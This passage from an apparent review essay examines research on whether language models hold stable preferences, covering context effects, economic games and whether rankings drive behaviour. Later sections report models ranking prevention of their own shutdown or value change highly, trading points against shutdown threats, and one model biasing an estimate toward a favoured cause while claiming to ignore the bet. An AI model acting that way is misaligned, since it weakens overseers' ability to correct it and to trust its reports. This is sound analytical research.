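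They then used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate which features attract or repel models. Obscenity had the largest effect, lowering a question's score by 463 points. A question whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking lost 310 points, so a model would pick it over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, meaning that the model avoids the question instead of flattering the user. However, each model labelled the questions itself, and a model that was reluctant to answer a question for some other reason might also have labelled it as uncomfortable. When the researchers used the labels that most models agreed on, the results changed most for obscene questions and uncomfortable truths. They think this strengthens their conclusion, since a model should respond to what it finds uncomfortable itself, but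 we would also expect this change if reluctance had influenced the labels.

The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, retail and finance. These choices were only partly consequential because the researchers cut off every reply after 300 tokens to save money, although the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

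### Position bias and cycles

Many of the models cared a great deal about which option came first. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term α to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_first − u_second + α)).

If α is zero, the order makes no difference. For Llama 3.3 70B choosing between work tasks, α was equivalent to 964 Elo points, so the odds of its picking the first of two equally attractive tasks were 257 to 1. Regardless of direction, the bias on these tasks averaged 417 points in models that never reason before answering and 101 in the rest. Fitting α separately removes the effect of order from the scores, as long as the bias is about the same size for every pair.

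The researchers counted preference cycles from the models' raw choices, without the correction. Because they randomised the order of the options, a model that always picked the first one would appear to choose at random, and a quarter of its triples would be circular. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. On the work tasks, leaving out the most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

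Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever their cause. This makes sense if the worry is that a trader could exploit the model, but less sense as a claim about preferences, because a model that ignores the content of the options has not revealed a contradictory ranking of them. Part of the apparent rise in coherence may only mean that better models read both options.

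The design also limits how strongly the absence of cycles supports a single ranking of all 200 questions. The researchers numbered the questions in each category from 1 to 20 and compared each question only with those that had the same number in the other categories. The questions therefore formed 20 separate groups of ten, and a cycle could appear only within a group. The researchers did not directly test whether the groups fit together into one ranking. The ranking of categories is better supported because all 20 groups contributed to it.

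### Costs inferred from medical decisions

A utility function should also predict what a chooser will do when the situation changes. Yamin and colleagues tested this in their diagnosis experiment, which covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or pass the case on. Let p be the probability of illness, and suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs m and passing the case on costs d. Then the expected costs are

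diagnose = 1 − p

rule out = m × p

pass on = d.

With m = 4 and d = 0.3, a model should rule out the illness when p is below 7.5%, diagnose it when p is above 70%, and pass the case on in between. If d were 0.05, it should pass the case on whenever p is between about 1% and 95%. Some models passed nearly every case on, so their fitted values of d were close to zero. Their decisions reveal very little about m, because a wide range of values of m would have led to the same choices.

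How bad the models said each kind of error was matched their decisions poorly. All four tended to say that a missed illness was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

Yamin and colleagues then changed the prompts and checked whether the fitted costs predicted the results. They first told the models which costs to use, and calculated how much each model's decisions should improve, measured by those costs, if it adopted them and kept its beliefs. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, so the fitted costs had some predictive value. The researchers then told the models the true probability of illness. If the models had kept the same costs and acted on the better information, the predictions should have worked again, but the correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only when the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions. A set of costs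 can therefore match most of a model's decisions under one prompt without carrying over to another.

### Where a consistent ranking could come from

A model trained on enough human writing can predict that most people would rather have $5,000 than a coffee mug. It could answer thousands of such questions consistently by giving the answer most people would give, without having any preference itself. This would also help explain why coherence rises with capability, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes about what the options mean and how people feel about them.

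Mazeika and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They found that the scales of more capable models resemble one another, and they suggest that overlapping training text is a major cause. They still deny that the models are merely parroting, because a single scale predicts so many choices. We agree that a preference can be real whatever its origin, since people also pick up tastes from those around them. But we would expect a single scale to predict choices just as well if a model were reporting typical human tastes.

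Looking inside the models does not settle this either. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear predictors to predict an outcome's score from a model's internal activity. These did little better than chance on a model with one billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as the fitted scale. But the same information might be present in a model that only represented how good most people would think an outcome was. Researchers could ask each model what it would prefer and what most people would prefer, then focus on the pairs of outcomes where its answers differ.

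Wang and colleagues argue that the aims of training do not easily explain many of the preferences they found. Developers want models to do tedious work and reward them for helping users, not for reflecting on silence and memory. This is a good reason to doubt that developers trained these preferences on purpose. But the preferences could be a side effect of post-training, or they could come from pretraining, since people often write about how much they hate tedious work. The researchers say they could not test either possibility because they had no access to the pretrained versions of the models. The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues is some evidence that post-training matters, because the pretrained model in that experiment showed little sign of Claude's preferences.

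The agreement between models also suggests a common source. Wang and colleagues compared every pair of models and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for the categories of question, though only 0.53 for the sectors of work. But the models did quite different things when the researchers gave them free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues also cite Buchanan and Foster, who found that every model they tested was averse to financial risk, but that the strength of this aversion varied significantly. Shared training text could explain the models' shared tendencies, but it explains less well why those tendencies differ in strength, which may depend more on how each developer trains its models.

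Finally, a ranking can be perfectly consistent without reflecting anything the chooser wants, as with the model that picked charities alphabetically. Suppose a model asked for a number between 1 and 100 nearly always says 42, and ranks the other numbers just as regularly. Few people would say that the model wants 42. Someone who wanted a particular number, perhaps for a house or a football shirt, would give up something else to get it. A researcher could test whether the model would do the same by attaching 42 to a task it usually avoids. If the model still avoided the task, its ranking would be evidence of how it answers questions about numbers and very little else.

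## Whether the ranking survives a change of context

The studies in the last section mostly used isolated questions, but a model usually makes choices while doing something else. For example, a user may ask for a news article that compares two countries, and the model has to decide which one to favour. The article is the deployment context of that choice. If a model ranks countries one way in news articles and another way in video scripts, a ranking measured with isolated questions may not describe its choices in either context.

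### Changes of form

Changing the deployment context gives the model a different job, whereas reordering the options, rewording the question or raising the temperature changes only the form of the question. A settled preference should survive these changes of form.

Language models' answers to survey questions often change with the format of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of different countries, which was 0.114. A shift of 0.114 is small, only about a third of one step on a four-point scale, but it is about as large as the differences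 that matter when asking which country's opinions a model shares.

Choices between two options seem more stable. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that the utilities fitted by Mazeika and colleagues stayed coherent when the questions were in other languages or followed unrelated text. But when Khan and colleagues let a model answer that it was indifferent, some of the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate. Some of the preferences in that study may therefore exist only because the model had to choose one of the options.

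### Ranking countries in five contexts

Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices from five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) in five contexts. The context they call neutral contained only the question. In the other four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In those contexts, a line before the options named the writing task, and a line after them told the model to reason within that task. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

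Their first experiment revisited an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North, roughly the richer countries. The models compared every pair of 15 countries on four matters of taste (which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture) and two questions closer to fact (which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). In every context, the models saw each pair 20 times in each order.

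For each model and question, the researchers compared every context with every other, making 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. With this much data even a small effect can be detected, and the 37% is not the share of choices that changed. On matters of taste, Llama 3.3 70B moved a country by an average of about one place out of 15 between contexts, and by six at most.

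Some of the shifts had a clear direction. Compared with its own average, every model favoured the Global North more in the neutral context and the Global South more in the vlog. On matters of taste, Llama 3.3 70B ranked Northern countries an average of 2.7 places above Southern ones in the neutral context, but only 0.7 places above them in the vlog.

The researchers repeated the experiment on this model with new wording and at other temperatures to check whether changes of form would also affect its choices. Changing the context had produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while rewording did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. The rewording was light, with the model "composing" a Reddit post, for example, instead of "writing" one. The test shows that context matters more than a small edit, but a more extensive paraphrase might have had a larger effect.

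The questions about life expectancy are a useful control because a country's life expectancy is the same whether someone is writing an essay or a vlog. The five models' answers to them still differed significantly in 16 of 50 comparisons (32%), not far below the 40% for matters of taste. So context can change a model's choices without changing a preference, perhaps by affecting how carefully the model recalls facts. Facts and tastes differed more clearly in the size of the shifts. Across contexts, the gap between North and South moved by 1.9 places on matters of taste and only 0.4 on the two factual questions.

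### Fifty outcomes and their exchange rates

In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues, covering human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own situation and world events. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context, and the researchers fitted separate utilities for each context.

The broad order held across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between any two, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation is high partly because many of the comparisons are easy, as they were in the original study. The finer order was less stable, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. World events moved least, by an average of 1.4 places out of 50, compared with 2.9 for human lives and 3.1 for animals.

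The researchers then asked how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. They set the score of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's score by another's. For example, if saving 100 dolphins scores 4 and saving 100 salmon scores 2, saving the dolphins is worth twice as much. They calculated this ratio in each of the five contexts and divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The result for the typical pair of outcomes was 2.47, averaged over the five models, and ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

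There are reasons to be careful about reading a factor of 2.47 as great instability. It compares the two most extreme of five estimates, so it would be above 1 even if they differed only by random error. Between two contexts, the rate typically changed by a factor of 1.55. The researchers also checked the effects of wording and temperature only for the country questions, so we can't tell how much either would have changed the exchange rates.

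The exchange rate also depends on which outcome is set to zero. Suppose a model likes "no change" less when it writes a Reddit post, so that the score for "no change" falls by 2 relative to everything else. Resetting that score to zero raises the dolphins from 4 to 6 and the salmon from 2 to 4. The exchange rate then falls from 2 to 1.5, although the model values dolphins and salmon exactly as it did before. This may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which strongly disliked "no change" in the Reddit context.

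Some changes don't depend on the zero point. For six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI from copying and modifying itself above averting one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog, and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who tested only the school essay would have reported a preference that mostly disappears in the other contexts.

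The models reasoned within each context before choosing, which seems to have made the effect larger. When Qwen3 30B had to answer immediately, its typical change in exchange rates fell from 2.33 to 1.36. If a model builds its preference while answering, more reasoning in a context gives that context more chance to shape the preference. But a model with a settled preference might use the extra reasoning to work out what would suit the article.

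### Shutdown, replacement and the neutral prompt

Four of the fifty outcomes concerned the model's own future: stopping an attempt to shut it down, stopping an attempt to change its values, obtaining 100 soldiers to protect its datacentre, and learning from a human that a new AI will replace it. Trhlik and colleagues list self-preservation among the least stable areas, but their figures only partly support this. Both Llama models and Qwen3 30B ranked the four outcomes in the same order in every context. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings in any two contexts differed by at most one swap of neighbouring outcomes. Only Mistral Small 4's ranking changed substantially.

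The positions of these outcomes relative to all the others changed more. They moved by an average of 2.7 places in the full list of fifty, close to the average of 2.5 for all outcomes. So a model may reliably prefer stopping a shutdown to being replaced, or the reverse, while context affects how much either matters compared with money or human lives. That comparison is the important one for safety, because a model that resists shutdown usually sacrifices something else to do so.

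Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a neutral prompt, which states no context, is itself a context. They reject the idea that it shows the model's real preferences while the writing tasks add distortions that cancel out on average, because the neutral results do not lie in the middle. All five models leaned further towards the North under the neutral prompt than they did on average, and only the Reddit context produced larger shifts in the ranking of outcomes. The models' reasoning under the neutral prompt also had a distinctive formal, essay-like style, with more hedging than in any other context.

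We agree that the neutral prompt does not give an average, but its result could still be the closest to what the model prefers. A person's private opinion may differ in the same direction from everything she writes for an audience, so averaging her essays and posts would not reveal it. Being an outlier is therefore weak evidence against the neutral result, and being the researchers' default is weak evidence for it.

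### Dividing money under different descriptions

In economic games, researchers can change how a choice is described while keeping its payoffs the same. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues did this with ten models that anyone can download in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper. In their version of the dictator game, player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, B gets that share and A keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a selfish player A should offer nothing.

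Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, while Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing. To measure this generosity, Cook and colleagues assumed that A values an offer at

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0),

where 1 − p is the share A keeps, α is A's dislike of keeping more than half, and β is A's dislike of keeping less than half. As long as the offer is below half, raising it by one point costs A one point of the pot but reduces the inequality by two. Offering half is therefore best if α is above 0.5, and offering nothing is best if it is below.

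Converted from logarithms, the estimates of α are between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models that varied enough to measure, and 0.17 for the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick. For people, the researchers give values of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two kinds of aversion, and they conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

The exact values are less certain than this suggests. The formula also contains a term λ for randomness, and the predicted offers depend only on (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ. If λ doubles while α rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and β from 1.5 to 3.5, the predictions stay the same, so offers in this game alone cannot distinguish the two cases. If a model usually offers half, though, its offers do show that α is above 0.5.

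Some of the generosity may also be a mistake. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% on the grounds that people commonly accept 40% to 50%. This is good advice in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here A loses nothing if the other player refuses. The model may have been drawing on research about the ultimatum game, so its offer is weak evidence that it cares about equality.

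The offers depended heavily on how the game was described. As an adviser to player A, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot. When it had to play A in a game described in the third person, it offered about 44%. Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader may offer a buyer a discount but receives the full price if the buyer declines. The models' offers then moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

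Assigned personas had much less effect. The researchers gave seven models descriptions of 60 fictional Americans, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia. Differences between personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models. This is weak evidence against the idea that context changes choices mainly by making a model adopt a different character. But there was no particular reason to expect these personas to disagree about fairness, and a set that included misers and philanthropists might have produced larger differences.

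### Who is shopping, and who is asking

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others as a practical matter, such as a routine replacement. The products and prices stayed the same, but the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a prompt about pleasure. Calling the purchase a treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account had the smallest.

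The choices were orderly within each kind of prompt. Models bought the premium version less often when its price rose and more often when its quality did. The largest of three Gemma 3 models was about three times as sensitive to the prompts as the smallest, so larger models were not reliably steadier. Letting four Qwen models reason before choosing did not reduce their sensitivity to the prompts, and increased it in two of them.

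Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring what the user wants. We find this convincing, because every prompt included a statement like "I need a chef's knife", so the model was buying for the user. A good human assistant would also buy a better knife for someone who wanted a treat than for someone who wanted a cheap replacement. If the models were doing this, a single preference for satisfying the user could explain both choices.

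Anthropic found that a model's choices can also depend on who is asking. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document describing its tests of the model), Anthropic gave the model a choice between two situations. In one, Anthropic made a change the model had suggested for its own welfare. In the other, the model gave a user minor help, such as saving several hours of work. The model chose the welfare change 59% of the time when the question was neutral, and 83% or 91% of the time (the card gives both figures) when the question began by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The same preface raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 47% to 80%.

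Changing the wording and order of the questions had much less effect. Across 30 such versions of each question, Claude Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer only 8% of the time. A researcher who tested only those versions would have called the preference stable. Naming the welfare team may have made the model care more about its welfare, but it also showed the model what the person asking was interested in.

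### When a different choice shows a different preference

A student might praise Switzerland in a school essay because its political system is easy to write about, then choose Brazil for a vlog because it looks better on camera. Her preference between the two countries need not have changed, since the best subject for an essay may not be the best subject for a video.

Cook and colleagues' currency trade is a disguised dictator game. The payoffs are identical, but an offer gives a discount to an institutional buyer instead of money to another player. Someone who cares about treating people fairly has no obvious reason to give a bank a discount, so a model with one stable set of values could share in the dictator game and keep everything in the currency trade.

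The vlog raises a different problem, because the model writes the script in the first person for the user to read out. This comes close to giving the model a persona, although Trhlik and colleagues say that a deployment context, unlike a persona, does not change who the model should act as. The user would be the one saying "I prefer Brazil", and the model may have chosen that line by guessing what such a person would say. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about what users expect.

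For many safety purposes, it does not matter why a model's choices change with context. If a model trades lives for money at one rate in an essay and another in a news article, testing it only in essays will not show how it behaves in news articles, whatever the cause. The cause does matter for deciding whether the model has a ranking at all, and experiments could help identify it.

To test whether the context has changed the options, a researcher could ask the model, while it writes an essay or a vlog script, which of two countries should receive a fixed donation that the text will never mention. If the model chose the same country in both contexts, the earlier difference probably arose because it was choosing a subject to write about.

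To test whether the model's choices depend on guesses about what the user wants, she could state the user's wishes and keep them the same in every context, for example by saying that the user will be equally happy with either country. She could also ask the model, in separate conversations, what the user would want in each context. If the model is choosing what it thinks the user wants, its choices should change when those predictions change, and they should change less once the prompt states the user's wishes.

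A changed preference would be the best explanation if the difference survived both tests and was larger than the shift on plain facts such as life expectancy. A changed preference should also affect what the model is willing to give up. Suppose a model would do a long, tedious task to secure the donation for Brazil while writing a vlog, but not while writing an essay, even though it knew that the money and the user's wishes were the same in both cases. The context would then have changed how much the model wanted the outcome, or led it to play a character who wanted it more.

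## Whether ranked outcomes guide behaviour on other tasks

People's preferences normally motivate them to act. Someone who wants an animal shelter to stay open might give it money or train harder for a sponsored run, as well as pick it from a list of good causes. To test whether language models' preferences also motivate them, researchers measure which outcomes a model ranks highly, attach those outcomes to another task, and see whether the model does the task differently.

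### Writing for a reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. They fitted Thurstone's formula to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Many of these were easy to predict because the outcomes differed in how many lives they saved, and the models almost always preferred saving more. But the utilities still predicted 92.1% of the left-out choices between policies, which had no such numbers to compare.

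The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, each piece was a competition entry, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. For each comparison, a model wrote one piece for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models then judged the two pieces without seeing which outcome each was written for.

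The piece written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, and the margin of error (48.7% to 53.6%) includes an even split. None of the seven models did reliably better on any of the four tasks. These percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons.

This result would mean little if the models could not vary the quality of their writing or the judges could not detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran a version in which every prompt offered funding for a children's hospital, and half also told the model to try as hard as it could. Pieces written with this instruction won 76.8% of the time. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" led to a 61.2% win rate.

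The researchers also checked whether the models were ignoring the sentence about the sponsor. They replaced the reward with something harmful, such as research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, and compared the results with a competition that had no reward. Excluding refusals, the pieces written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time, so the models were reading the sentence and it could affect how well they wrote.

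This control also points to a weakness in the main comparison. In three of the four areas, even the outcomes a model ranked lowest were good ones, such as saving one Norwegian or one jellyfish, so a writer who would be glad to fund either outcome has little reason to do worse work for one of them. The fourth area, policies, was different because the models ranked proposals such as a total ban on abortion at the bottom. In *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a blog post about the study, Ackerman reports that the high-ranked side did significantly better only where the gap in utility was largest, and that this difference came entirely from policies. The models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low, rather than better for those they ranked high. This is one result among many and could be due to chance, but it fits the result for the harmful causes.

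### Advice, refusals and estimates

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked for effects on a wider range of behaviour. They measured how five models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, a user then asked the models which of two recipients to give to. The models' advice followed their rankings almost exactly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking guides other behaviour.

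The models' refusals are more informative, because nobody had asked them to express a preference by refusing. All five refused to give advice more often when the recipients ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. In three of the models, the reasons for refusing changed too. These models almost always said the decision was personal when they refused to advise on their favourite recipients. They said so in only 51% to 61% of refusals for their least favourite recipients, and appealed to neutrality more often. The ranking may not have caused any of this, since a controversial recipient could rank low and also make a model cautious.

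Slama and colleagues found much less of an effect on task performance. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher, but for one of them accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. A third showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks with software tools, including hacking challenges, the recipient made no significant difference. The researchers used only ten recipients for these longer tasks and ran each combination five times, so they could have missed a small effect.

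*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found clearer effects by letting the model's answer decide the outcome directly. In one test, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that, because of a bet, money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most of the models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised this to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet.

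Betley and colleagues also tested a model's own finer ranking, which the bet did not do because it set a good cause against a bad one. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then asked them in separate conversations to break a tie for a user by choosing between two activities at random. The GPT and Gemini models, and some of the Claude models, more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. This bias remained even when the models had a clock they could use to make a random choice.

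These rankings influenced a model's answer when the answer was a choice of recipient, activity or number on one side of a threshold. They had little or no effect on how well a model wrote an essay or answered questions about a passage. In one exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, however, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the person receiving it. Completing the transfer would have produced the outcome directly, whereas an essay first had to win a competition.

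### From choice questions to games

Preferences do not always carry over from one kind of choice to another either. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models fifteen sets of choice questions of the kind economists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment. The models also played three games in which a player's own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with an environmental outcome. The researchers described preferences in both settings with the same formula, which apart from a scaling factor is

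U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and v say how much the model cares about earnings, inequality and the environment. The number a says how the weight on earnings divides between the two players: at 0 the model cares only about its own, and at 0.5 it cares about both equally.

A small difference in a can reverse what a player should do. Suppose that in one game, each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to her and gives her partner 0.8. If she cares only about earnings, contributing a token changes her utility in proportion to

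−0.4(1 − a) + 0.8a,

which is positive whenever a is above one third. A player with a = 0.5 should contribute everything, and one with a = 0 should contribute nothing.

The models' answers to the choice questions implied that a was about 0.5 for all three, but their play implied that it was close to 0 in every game. Abels and colleagues also used the preferences from the questions to predict what the models would do in the final round, where bad planning could not explain a mistake because no later rounds remained to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted.

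Preferences fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others. Much of the evidence comes from models with persona instructions that told them what to care about. These instructions were the same in every game, so they account for some of the agreement. But *a* was also near 0 in all three games when the models had no persona. The models may treat a game as something to win and a question about sharing money as a test of fairness. If so, their choices are fairly stable within each kind of situation, but a researcher who measured only one kind would predict the other badly.

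The formula does not establish what the models were trying to do. Abels and colleagues also estimated how far ahead each model planned, how often it repeated its last move and how often it chose at random, and they acknowledge that their method cannot uniquely separate preferences from errors. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate them.

### Trading points against shutdown

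*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would give up points to avoid a threat to themselves. The researchers told eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points, and to get as many points as possible. But choosing 3 carried a threat, such as shutdown, deletion or closer human oversight, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. A model that cared about both points and shutdown should choose 3 when the threat is small and a lower number when it is large. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

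Mikaelson and colleagues found a coherent trade-off in only five of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and no trade-off in 26. These figures probably understate the models' coherence. The researchers counted a model that always took three points as having no trade-off, although a chooser who cared only about points would do the same. To count as coherent, a model's choices also had to move in one direction at every step up in severity, and with 50 answers at each level, a single answer could break this rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking three points to never taking them as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe, but the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the change was not perfectly steady.

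A greater concern is that some models may have reacted to the word "shutdown" rather than to the threat. The curve the researchers fitted to GPT-4o's choices implies that the model would choose 3 only about 10% of the time even at zero severity, which meant no shutdown. In an earlier experiment by Keeling and colleagues, where the threat was pain, some models similarly treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely".

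A model might also avoid shutdown only because it could not earn points afterwards. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that it was the final round, which should have removed any points-based reason to stay on. They report that the results did not fit a model that was simply maximising its score. This test gives weaker evidence than the main experiment because they collected only ten answers at each level.

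### Why a reward might change nothing

Ackerman concludes in *Do LLMs Have Desires* that we should assume these models have no desires until someone finds evidence that they do. The simplest explanation of why the rewards in the writing competition had no effect is that the model can say which outcome is better but doesn't want either of them. However, the controls only partly rule out other explanations.

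The models may not have believed in the sponsor. When a commenter raised this possibility, Ackerman replied in *Do LLMs Have Desires* that the harmful causes had affected the writing in the same prompts, and that the models' written reasoning much more often suggested that they took the scenario at face value. The reasoning is useful evidence, but the result for harmful causes is less so, because a model trained not to help with weapons might do worse work whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes the prompt. A model could also believe in the sponsor but expect a slightly better essay to barely change its chance of winning. Researchers could test this by making the size of the donation depend directly on the essay's quality.

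Rewards could also have no effect if the models were already doing their best. That seems to be the case on standard tests of science, maths and coding, where even the strongest instruction to try hard made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore used writing tasks, where the models clearly had room to improve. The instruction to try hard easily beat a prompt without it, whereas the high-ranked rewards won only 48.6% of the time against that same prompt.

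But the instruction may have worked without making the models try harder in the way people do. It said that a merely adequate essay would not be enough, which changed the request, and the models responded with longer pieces and rarer words. A model that always gives users what they seem to want would do this, and would ignore the sponsor because it does not change the request. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of their preferences. In that case, preferences should affect responses most when the request leaves room for them, as when a user asks for advice or for an estimate that nobody can check.

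People also respond to rewards partly because they need a reason to make an effort when they are tired or would rather do something else. There is no evidence that revising an essay tires a model or keeps it from something it would rather do, so it is unclear why a bigger reward should make it revise more. Zhou and Ackerman did not run the competition with people, so we don't know how much better a person would write to save sixty lives than to save one.

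The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these rankings do not work as incentives to write well, but much weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. It also counts against one way of defending the first of the three main views. If a preference is a disposition to choose, a model can have one without working harder for what it chooses, but then "preference" implies less about a model than it does about a colleague or a dog.

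### What could count as a stake

A model's choice can determine which task it does without the outcome mattering to the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the models had to perform the tasks they picked, but that alone does not make converting 160 temperatures worse for them than converting 80. Ackerman also suggests in *Do LLMs Have Desires* that when models report how much they like a task, they may be predicting how well they will do it.

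The points in the shutdown game are not clearly a stake for the model either, since they matter only because the prompt tells it to collect them. The game therefore measures how a model weighs an instruction against a threat.

Researchers can look for a stake, without first deciding whether anything can be good or bad for a model, by testing whether the model will give up something it otherwise reliably pursues. Training makes models pursue accurate and helpful answers, so giving a worse answer is the closest thing they have to making a sacrifice. By this standard, the donation in the giraffe bet was a stake for the models that shifted their estimates. Those models gave up little, because nobody knows how many spots there are and many numbers are defensible. Researchers could test for a larger sacrifice by asking a question that the model can answer correctly.

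Researchers could test tedious work in the same way, by letting a model skip a long list of conversions if it accepts a less accurate result for the user on another task. A model that only slightly favours the shorter list would do the conversions. If the model accepted the worse result, and more often as the list grew longer, that would be good evidence that it has a stake in avoiding the task.

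### Inferring a motive to survive

In the experiments on deployment contexts, some models ranked stopping their own shutdown above other outcomes when asked to choose. This ranking may not reflect a motive, because models in the writing competition ranked some outcomes far above others and still did not work harder for the ones they ranked higher. Zhou and Ackerman did not offer any model its own survival as a reward. The closest outcome on their lists was saving one artificial intelligence, which two of the seven models ranked among their bottom three in the animal category, near the cockroach.

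The competition also does not rule out that models will act to stay on. An agent that can edit a shutdown script controls the outcome directly, as the models did in the giraffe bet, without having to win anything first. A model could also resist shutdown without ranking survival highly, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. This plausibly explains much of the resistance in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues.

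*Beyond Mimicry* comes closer to testing a survival motive, and its results differ between models and between threats. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid even the mildest threat of deletion, but its choices did not change with the severity of the shutdown threat. These responses could be consistent, since a system can be restarted after a shutdown but may not be recoverable after deletion. GPT-5 usually took the three points even under the most severe threat of shutdown. Mikaelson and colleagues used only one basic wording for each threat, so these patterns may partly reflect how each model responds to particular words.

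A stronger test would use a bet like the one about giraffes, but with the model's own future at stake. The researcher could ask for a number that the model knows, and say that an answer above some threshold will delay the model's replacement by a year. In other conversations, an answer below the threshold would delay it. If the model had a motive to survive, its errors should favour whichever side kept it running, and become more common as the delay grew. They should also mostly disappear when the delay applied to another company's model, whereas a model that was only protecting AI systems in general would give wrong answers for that one too.

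## Whether different personas share one mechanism of preference

A researcher testing whether a model would give wrong answers to delay its own replacement has to decide what "its own" refers to. Every answer comes from a network with fixed weights, from a persona that may appear in many conversations, and from one instance of that persona in a single conversation. A preference ranking fitted to thousands of choices could belong to any of the three.

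### What could count as the chooser

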